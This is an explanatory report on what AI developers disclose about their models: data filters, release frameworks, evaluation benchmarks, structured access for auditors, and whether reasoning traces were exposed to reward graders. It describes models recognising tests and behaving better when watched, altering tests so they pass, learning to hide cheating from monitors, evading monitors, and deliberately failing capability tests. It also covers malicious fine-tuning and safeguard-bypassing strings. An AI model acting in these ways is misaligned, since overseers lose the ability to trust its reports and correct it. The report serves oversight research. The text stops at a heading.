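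The argument against publishing a filter is that it can also help attackers find the material it removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out than by the methods they tried. If the attacker's main obstacle is getting good data, as O'Brien and colleagues believe, publishing the rejected documents would remove that obstacle. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues more broadly that releasing training data and code along with the weights gives attackers more to work with.

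O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and models but withheld their filtered pretraining dataset as a precaution. Withholding it protects less than it seems to, because the source text is public and someone with a working copy of the filter could run it and keep what it rejects. That person would still have to sort through a very large number of documents, since the blocklist caught 8.4% of the total and much of that was ordinary biology. A precise filter would help an attacker more, because nearly everything it rejected would be useful to them.

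A developer can limit this risk by deciding separately how to release each part of its filtering work. Other developers can learn most of what they need from the general design of the filter, the share of text it removed and the before-and-after scores, which are of very little use to an attacker. The exact term list and the trained classifier are more sensitive, especially when the source text is public. The rejected documents help attackers most, and they help other developers least because each developer has its own data to filter. Material of intermediate sensitivity can be put under a form of structured access, as is already done with WMDP's biology documents, which researchers must register to download.

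### What developers should show before release

Two proposals would make experiments like these a condition for releasing weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by Tse and colleagues in November 2026, asks a developer to assess the most a well-resourced outsider could get from the model by modifying it. The developer should simulate malicious fine-tuning and other alterations, as OpenAI did, and give auditors full access to the weights. It should also compare the model with tools people already have, and repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the training data, the training method or how it releases the model.

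The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for versions that someone has deliberately made harmful, and the developer can publish the weights with documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the weights in stages or restrict access to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues want the limits set lower for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer cannot add controls after release. They consider filtered training data one of the most durable protections available, but not sufficient alone.

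Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released its own GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first. The company then opened wider API access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, wrote their proposal in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. They put more of the burden of proof on the developer, who should release weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models could remain open. If a model was above the threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download the weights under rules like those of UK Biobank, which shares medical data with vetted scientists.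 Alternatively, they could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any level of openness, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world would then go without them.

The proposals differ most over who decides whether to release a model. Tse and colleagues want outside audits, especially for open models that surpass the best closed ones, but would let the developer decide. Özcan and colleagues object that under such voluntary arrangements, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

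Neither proposal gives a number for how much lower the limits for open weights should be. Tse and colleagues take their red lines from a companion framework and leave the safety margin to an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and society's defences. A developer whose model solves 81% of hacking tasks could therefore rate it green because a public model already scores higher, or yellow because its predecessor solved only a third.

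## Publishing evaluations: results, test questions and test software

Moonshot defended its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro with scores from a hacking test that only Moonshot could run. A developer can publish a test's results and still withhold its questions or software. The results show how well a model did on the test. Publishing the questions lets other people repeat it, but the questions can end up in training data or reveal dangerous knowledge. A second team can get a different score from the same questions if its software, prompts or scoring rules differ.

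### Results

People learn little from a score about how to build a model or carry out an attack. Rivals learn which abilities they have to match, and someone who wants to misuse AI learns which model to pick. Governments and the public gain more, because they have few other ways to find out what a closed model can do.

SecureBio publishes all its model scores on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years. It runs the tests with the same settings so that readers can compare models fairly. Leading models have outscored the human experts and are still improving.

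Comparisons like this are rare because companies mostly test their own models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (June 2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. They could seldom see how one company's model did on another's test, except on public tests where most models already scored near the top. They found no information about biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They pointed out that companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport, since a worrying result brings extra safety work.

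### When questions get into the training data

Contamination happens when a model trains on questions later used to test it. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of the questions, reworded versions, and other questions from the same source. All three can raise a model's score without a matching rise in its general ability.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of small language models, the largest with 344 million weights, on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems. Scores on MATH rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number. A popular test may appear on many websites, but a developer that removes duplicates from its data would keep far fewer copies than that.

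Contamination late in training needs fewer copies of the test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model with about seven billion weights on three datasets and gave each version the same six tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests | 53.3% |
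| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

Adding the test questions gave the model more than half the improvement it got from 80 times as much uncontaminated training data. Its score nearly doubled on one mathematics competition but didn't change on another.

The French and English model suite *Gaperon* (2025) includes a model with eight billion weights that its developers deliberately trained on test questions. The gains were smaller than they had expected, enough to match the leading models of its size but not to beat them by much. They note that when a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders have to trust that it did not train on test questions. Anyone can search public training data for them.

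The most recent of these studies, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), calibrated its contamination detector on 74 models fine-tuned under known conditions, most of them on leaked test questions. It then applied the detector to 47 publicly released models. Contamination had raised their scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changed which model ranked above another.

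That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less so for someone making safety decisions, which often depend on whether a score crosses a fixed threshold. Contamination makes a model look more capable, so on a test of dangerous knowledge it would tend to cause unnecessary caution. But a developer could also use published questions to make its model look less capable than it is, by training it to fail those questions while leaving most of the related knowledge in place.

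### Marker strings and private test sets

To keep a published test out of training data, its creators can put a marker string, or canary, in every file: a long sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can then search their data for the string and delete any file that contains it. Outsiders can ask a finished model to complete the string, and if the model succeeds, it was probably trained on a file that contained it.

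The method depends on developers running the search. It also fails when someone rewrites the questions or copies them to another website without the marker. A model that can complete the string may have learned it from a web page about the test, so completing it doesn't prove that the model learned the answers.

A private test set gives stronger protection, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes and have to trust whoever runs the test. The questions are also hard to keep secret when the model is closed, because the tester must send them to the developer's servers, and the developer could save them unless a contract or a technical barrier prevents it.

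Test creators can also publish some questions and keep others of the same difficulty private. If a model does much better on the public questions, it has probably trained on them. Outsiders can still inspect part of the test, but running the private questions on a developer's servers risks exposing them each time.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

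When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that they associated with recognising a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Part of its good behaviour therefore probably depended on noticing the test, although suppressing those patterns may have had other effects too. The experiment used artificial scenarios and doesn't show how much of the recognition came from published tests in the training data.

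Publication could plausibly make it easier for models to tell when they are being tested. Papers and example conversations show what a typical safety test looks like, and a model that trains on them may learn to spot new tests of the same kind. A marker string helps only if developers also filter these descriptions out of the training data. Testers have more reason to keep their scenarios private when they are studying how a model behaves than when they are only checking whether it can solve a mathematics problem. A model can't solve a hard problem just by noticing that it is in a test, though it could deliberately fail.

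### Two tests of dangerous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the questions in their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, but chose them to be less dangerous than the knowledge they wanted to measure. There are 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that existing tests held back research on making models safer because they were private and covered few kinds of attack.

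WMDP sorts knowledge into three levels. It treats general facts, such as what ransomware is, as harmless and worth keeping in a model, and instructions for making a weapon as too dangerous to publish. Its questions test the level in between, which is knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. A model that lacks this knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

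Specialists flagged questions they thought sensitive, and the team removed them. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, where most of the concerns lay, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the team kept the most hazardous questions private and used them to test unlearning, a technique that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Removing the knowledge behind the public questions also lowered scores on the private ones, which is some evidence that the milder public questions are a reasonable substitute.

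Publishing the questions has helped defenders. Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut one small model's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by only one point. The method also removed a lot of the model's knowledge of ordinary virology. Other researchers still use the released material, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a newer method that lowers the biology and cybersecurity scores further. O'Brien and colleagues could measure the effect of their data filter because WMDP was public.

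The drawback of safer questions is that a high score on them is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues warn that a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz, and leading models had nearly reached the top score by mid-2025.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to practical work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists, and that it had 322 questions at launch. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image, and asks for the cause or the next step. The creators wanted to test know-how that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. TakeOverBench's *Biological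 weapons development* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48%, and quotes Anthropic as saying that major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum.

Sharing the questions only with selected labs, a form of structured access, lets several companies use the same test and lowers the risk that the questions will appear in training data. Restricting access matters more for VCT than for WMDP, because VCT's value depends on its answers being hard to find, and a complete public answer key would also be a guide to troubleshooting work with viruses. But researchers outside the arrangement can't examine the questions.

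The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, which releases open-weight models, notes that VCT's creators also left out explicitly hazardous material. The report gives the full set as 279 questions and includes results only for those without images. Its score therefore isn't directly comparable with one from the original 322 questions, though the percentages alone wouldn't show that.

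### Test software

Two teams can give a model the same questions and get different scores. Li and colleagues counted the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, out of A, B, C and D, as its answer. A team that let the model reason first might get a higher score. Li and colleagues used a specific version of EleutherAI's public evaluation software to keep the prompts consistent.

The UK's AI Security Institute released its test software, Inspect, in 2024. Inspect sends questions to a model, gives the model tools and a sealed-off computer, scores the answers and keeps a log of each run. Outside contributors have since written ready-to-run versions of many public tests for it, and METR has switched to Inspect for its task-length measurements.

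In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, software that tests a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. A researcher describes a scenario, one AI model acts it out with the model under test over many turns, and another grades the transcript. The UK institute used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can write new scenarios, so Anthropic could publish the software without revealing every scenario it might use later.

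Publishing test software, like publishing training code, mostly saves work for small teams. The risk is higher if the software includes difficult tasks that a program can score, because developers can use those tasks for reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this when it trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges for its worst-case test. Publishing a hacking test with automatic scoring could help others train a model that is better at hacking, while publishing only the software would help them very little.

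### Judging a result without the questions

If a test is too dangerous to publish, a reader needs other information to judge its result. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies.

| Subject | What the report should state |
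|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the ability, how, and what score would be worrying; one sample question and answer |
| Test design | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, how grading worked |
| Model tested | Exact version, which safeguards were on, how testers drew out its best performance |
| Model's score | Average or best result, number of runs, margin of error |
| Comparison | How well humans did and who they were, or another reference point |
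| Conclusion | What the results imply, what would prove that wrong, any disagreements, and how long staff had to review them before release |

Each item affects how a reader should interpret the score. If a developer tested the model only with its safeguards on, for example, a low score may only mean that it refused to answer. The number of questions gives a rough margin of error:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

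For a score of 48%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way with 322 questions and about 14 with 48 questions. The formula assumes the questions are a random sample and doesn't cover mistakes in the answer key.

McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to black out most of the sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The developer can show other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This is practical because several developers already share many details of their tests with such bodies, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Readers still have to trust the body and its access to the evidence.

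Much of what companies leave out would not be dangerous to publish. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which described a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was five times that baseline, or 125%. Readers couldn't tell whether that threshold was reachable because the report omitted the maximum possible score, even though publishing it would have given an attacker no useful information.

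STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A report on a badly designed test can meet every criterion, though it would then contain enough detail for outsiders to find the faults.

### The withheld US testing framework

The US government has withheld its entire voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The White House said it had finalised the framework on 1 August 2026 but described its contents only in general terms, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. He argues that the framework lets officials influence which companies can release products, and who may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

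In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI commentator Marcus (2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it reached with the group that month.

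In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records ran to 60 pages: the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order on AI security, and 46 pages of correspondence telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government withheld the framework by citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice. It withheld the correspondence partly because the names in it came from companies' confidential customer lists. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

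Customer lists are ordinary commercial secrets, and specific test questions would lose value if developers could train on them. But a seven-page framework is unlikely to contain a full set of questions. It could more plausibly set out which models the government reviews, what it looks for and what happens when a model does badly. A company could report much of that under STREAM without revealing a question. The government said it could not separate out any part for release. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers or what it requires, so they can't tell what it means that a model has been reviewed.

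## What outside safety researchers need and use

Outside researchers can study only the parts of a model they can access, and answering different safety questions requires different parts. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) collected the safety papers that five AI organisations had published since 2020, added papers that cited them, and kept the 66 that met their relevance criteria. They recorded how each paper's researchers had accessed the models they studied.

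| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Public model | Several of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models follow users' wishes) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resistance to attacks and unusual inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model, and interpretability researchers often had to inspect or change a model's internal activity. Only evaluation research made much use of APIs, because it mostly consists of asking models questions and scoring their answers.

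Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers and used their own organisation's models in 26. Academics wrote 18. They had that kind of access in one, used public models in ten and used an API in five.

The sample probably exaggerates how much safety research uses private models, because Bucknall and Trager started from the companies' own publications. The counts also leave out projects that researchers gave up on for lack of access, since those produced no papers.

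Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers to find out about abandoned projects. Seven of them, all employed mainly by universities, said access to models largely decided which projects they took on. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but had no practical way to fine-tune one.

Eight researchers complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. If a model behaves worryingly after training with human feedback, for example, a researcher who can't see the training data can't tell whether the model copied the behaviour from an example or developed it without one. In one published case, a one-line description of the training would have stopped a researcher from attributing a model's odd behaviour to human-feedback training, which the researcher later learned the developer had not used.

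Outside researchers may not even know which model they are testing. In 2026 several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting a Mythos-class model or a lesser one under the same name.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a separate API for research. Researchers could use it to find out which model they were using and how the developer had trained it, see the probability of each possible next token, and fine-tune the model. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat an experiment. Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to give sensitive details only to trusted researchers who agreed not to share them, since rivals can use even a model's size as a target for their own work. Such an agreement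 could also stop the researchers from publishing results that depend on those details.

### What queries alone can miss

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but can't prove that a fault is absent, however many prompts they try. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might tailor its answers to flatter users' politics. An auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but even if they match, a different question might expose the bias. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from it. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers, though a more powerful classifier might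 still succeed.

Weights also make it easier to search for faults. Software can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the model's output, and so find strings of apparent nonsense that get past its safeguards. A person typing prompts would almost never come across these. Fine-tuning can also uncover abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did.

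Casper and colleagues treat information about how a developer built the model as a separate kind of access. Auditors who have the developer's code and settings can avoid the weeks or months of trial and error that setting up a fine-tuning run can take. The developer's test results show them what it has already checked. They can use the training data to trace a fault to its source. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that others had overlooked.

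Casper and colleagues base this argument on what each technique can do. They did not test how many faults auditors find in the same model with different levels of access, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least query access. Queries test the actual system, work on any architecture and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. An audit of the weights alone could miss filters or instructions that the company adds around the model. But the paper assumes that the answers reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is less certain now that models sometimes recognise a test. Auditors therefore have good reason to want access to the weights as well as queries.

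There is still little evidence on these questions. In their position paper *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) cite Bucknall and Trager's study as one of the few exceptions. They recommend that evaluators measure how each form of access changes a model's dangerous abilities and its resistance to attack. They also warn against treating access as a single scale from closed to open, because more access to one component does not help equally with every task.

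### The least disclosure that each question needs

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal mechanisms, but they often don't need its training data. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran place names through Meta's Llama 2 models, whose weights are public, and recorded the internal activity. They then trained simple regression models, called probes, that could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. They did not need to know which documents the Llama models had learned geography from.

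Researchers who want to know what a model has memorised need its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues tested models that EleutherAI had trained on the public Pile dataset. They gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. Larger models reproduced more, and passages that were repeated many times in the training data were more likely to be reproduced. In principle, researchers could run this test on a closed model through an API if the developer released the training data. With the weights, they can run as many prompts as their computers allow, on a model that will not change during the experiment.

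The OLMo models let researchers work back from an answer to the training data. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in that data that match a response word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that passage, but not that the passage caused the answer.

Researchers need still more material to study how a trait develops. For *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained 16 models, with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, and published 154 snapshots of each. They gave the models their training text in the same order, so researchers can compare models of different sizes at the same point in training. The snapshots show when a trait appears. To test what causes it, researchers also need the data and code, so that they can change the text and repeat part of the run. To test this for gender bias,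 Biderman and colleagues went back to a late snapshot, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished the training again. The resulting models showed less bias.

To judge whether a model's reasoning traces are useful evidence of what it is doing, researchers first need to know whether training rewarded or penalised the traces. They may need only a few sentences from the developer to learn this. Anthropic gave this information in two short paragraphs of its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

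| Research question | Least sufficient disclosure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model represent something internally? | Weights | Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama 2 |
| What has a model memorised, and from where? | Training data, with weights or extensive queries | Carlini and colleagues' tests on the Pile; OLMoTrace |
| When and why did a trait appear? | Snapshots, training data and code | Biderman and colleagues' pronoun experiment on Pythia |
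| Did training give the model a reason to disguise its reasoning? | A statement of what the reward system could see, and how often | Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview |

Releasing the material in the first three rows can also help rivals or people who want to misuse a model. The statement in the last row helps neither group much.

Access to the material doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack test of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and treats the result as a pilot. The result is also weak evidence about later checks, because a paper can't cite a replication that comes after it.

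### How rewards can make reasoning misleading

Developers and researchers read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour that the final answer does not show. A model asked to fix a program might write in its trace that it will alter the tests so that they pass. A monitor that reads the trace can flag the cheating even though the tests pass.

If the reward system gives 1 point when the tests pass, a model that cheats to pass them earns 1 point whether or not it mentions the cheating in its trace, so training gives it no reason to hide the cheating. If the system also deducts half a point for any mention of cheating in the trace, cheating openly earns 0.5, while cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. An honest attempt that passes the tests also earns 1, but on a hard task it may rarely pass. The developer meant the penalty to discourage cheating, but it teaches the model to leave cheating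 out of the trace that the monitor reads.

This can happen by accident. Many reward systems use another language model as a grader, and if the grader's input includes the reasoning, it may give a lower score when that reasoning looks careless or dishonest. Rewarding confident or tidy reasoning has the same flaw, because the model can learn to sound confident or tidy without reasoning any better.

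An outside researcher can't tell from a clean trace whether the model behaved well or learned to leave out incriminating details. OpenAI also shows users only summaries of the traces, to hinder distillation, so outsiders depend even more on what the developer tells them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had still avoided training on the model's reasoning. Four months later, the report on Mythos Preview disclosed an exception. A technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

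Anthropic did not know how much this had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or reasoning without showing it. In one reassuring test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so the exact wording did not contain hidden useful information. The test can't show whether the model had left something out of its written reasoning.

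The AI safety research organisation Redwood Research describes two earlier cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, or reasoning trace). Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to the oversight system, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. With Opus 4.6, a separate technical error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples but came near the end of training, where it may have had more influence.

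Redwood thought that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward system would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of the inputs contained reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 would contain it is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work could have produced a process reliable enough to protect Mythos.

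Redwood could work this out because Anthropic had published the percentage and the types of task. Rivals learned that Anthropic trains its models on office work and computer use, which is obvious from its products, and that reward code should not have access to the model's reasoning, which the field already believed. Anthropic blacked out some nearby passages to protect intellectual property but left these details in. The disclosure mainly put Anthropic's reputation at risk, which may give other companies a reason not to publish such details even when rivals would learn nothing from them.

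In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then found that it had made a similar mistake, letting graders see the reasoning during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered this by building a system that automatically detects such exposure and running it on past training runs. Outsiders had been judging from the models' behaviour and what they had heard about OpenAI's efforts, and could not have found the error themselves.

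OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. It shared an early draft with Redwood, whose assessment is in *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The reviewer mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news alone would have caused. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure had taught the models to stop mentioning things such as a wish for power.

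The reviewer's main difficulty was that OpenAI had not said how much reinforcement learning it had done, because that figure is commercially sensitive. As an illustration, the reviewer supposed a run of ten trillion tokens, with exposed reasoning in 1.5% of it and a change in the grader's score in at most 1% of those cases:

10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

Even after this scaling down, the affected training could exceed all the training in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning traces. A small percentage of a very large run may therefore not be reassuring.

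OpenAI partly solved this problem without revealing the size of the run. It said, without giving totals, that all but one of the several experiments in which it had deliberately exposed reasoning involved more affected samples than any released model. The reviewer found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but thought that rare mentions of bad intentions might disappear faster.

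The first draft also left out information the reviewer needed to judge key claims. OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before publication, but the reviewer warned that the post would not convince a reader who assumed the worst about anything OpenAI left unsupported.

### What else affects a reasoning trace

A model's reasoning traces can be misleading even if its developer truthfully says it never rewarded reasoning. Redwood's reviewer notes that training on final answers can also change the reasoning. Models also learn from the outputs of earlier models and may pick up their behavior. Anthropic acknowledges this second possibility for Mythos Preview, which it trained early on with transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had been trained to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

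A model's architecture can also affect how much of its reasoning researchers can read. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth and that its traces are much less legible than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A network with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so more of the reasoning can happen without appearing as text.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card as reporting that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It saw no sign that they were hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for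 controlling its own reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is mixed, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be better at keeping something out of it.

A useful statement would therefore cover whether any reward code or grader received the reasoning as input, and if so, roughly how often and at what stage. It would also cover whether the model had trained on older models' traces and whether it does much of its reasoning outside the text. Most of this would fit in a paragraph. The last item would help rivals most because it suggests a design they might want to copy, though they would still have to make it work.

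### From small open models to large closed ones

Most outside researchers can examine the internals only of models with public weights, so their work helps with closed models only if the findings carry over. Some findings do carry over. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

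Quantities measured in one model carry over less well to another. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used small Pythia models to predict which passages the 12-billion-weight version would memorise. The smallest models missed most of them. All the models came from the same family and had trained on the same data, so the prediction should have been easier than one about a closed model from another company. The research on reasoning traces has a similar problem if frontier training runs use far more reinforcement learning than the experiments did.

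A small model may also lack the ability a researcher wants to study. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees raised this problem. One wanted to know how models keep track of variables, as when a user says x stands for one word and y for another. GPT-4 did this easily, but the best open models of the time struggled, so it was hardly worth looking for the mechanism inside them.

This obstacle has shrunk since 2023. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and the best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. The cost of running them is a bigger problem. A university group that could study Pythia on a few chips may not be able to afford the hardware for Kimi K3.

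Two models with similar scores don't necessarily work the same way, though. An open model that writes out its reasoning could be a poor guide to a closed one with recurrent depth, even if both solve the same problems. Outside researchers can use open models to develop a method and learn what to look for, but someone has to test a particular closed model to find out how strongly an effect appears in it.

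### Access without publication

A developer can allow such tests without releasing anything. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own software on the model through an API designed to prevent them from copying the weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them for the developer to run on the real one. The API isn't fully secure, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

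Casper and colleagues think the risk of leaks from auditors could be similar to the risk from employees, or perhaps smaller, because competitors regularly try to recruit a lab's researchers. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality contracts and rules against conflicts of interest. Labs already share some material this way. For example, METR received non-public evidence for its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

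Outside testers have also seen some models before they were finished. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given them early snapshots of o3 as well as candidates for the final version. The groups it worked with included the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research.

*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops, with the right to publish their findings. Ten days later the company announced that outside groups could run safety assessments while it was training and evaluating its models. It said it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work and was in talks with groups including METR and Redwood, but it did not name any partners or set terms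 of access.

The week before, Anthropic had said it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it is both a customer and a paid evaluator. Anthropic itself wrote that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist.

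Outside researchers also want to use the strongest models in their own work. *Model access for third-parties* argues that lab employees may increasingly have better models than outsiders do, and that equal access would let outside groups direct a large amount of AI labour towards safety. An agreement that covers only testing would not let them use the models this way.

The usefulness of OpenAI's offer will depend on the missing terms. A tester who can only send prompts to a half-trained model may notice when a bad behaviour first appears, but would probably not discover that a grader had been receiving the model's reasoning. With access to a random sample of the graders' inputs, the tester could find a large error of that kind in a few hours, while there is still time to correct the training. If the terms omit the right to publish that Altman promised, the tester might be able to report the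 error only to OpenAI.

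## What redacted reports and transparency audits show

Outsiders learn how a company built a model mostly from the company's own documents, and the company decides what to leave out. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the network design behind most language models, trained on public and licensed data and refined with human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture, including the model's size, or about the hardware, amount of computing, dataset construction or training method. It explained this in one sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

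### Two reasons in one sentence

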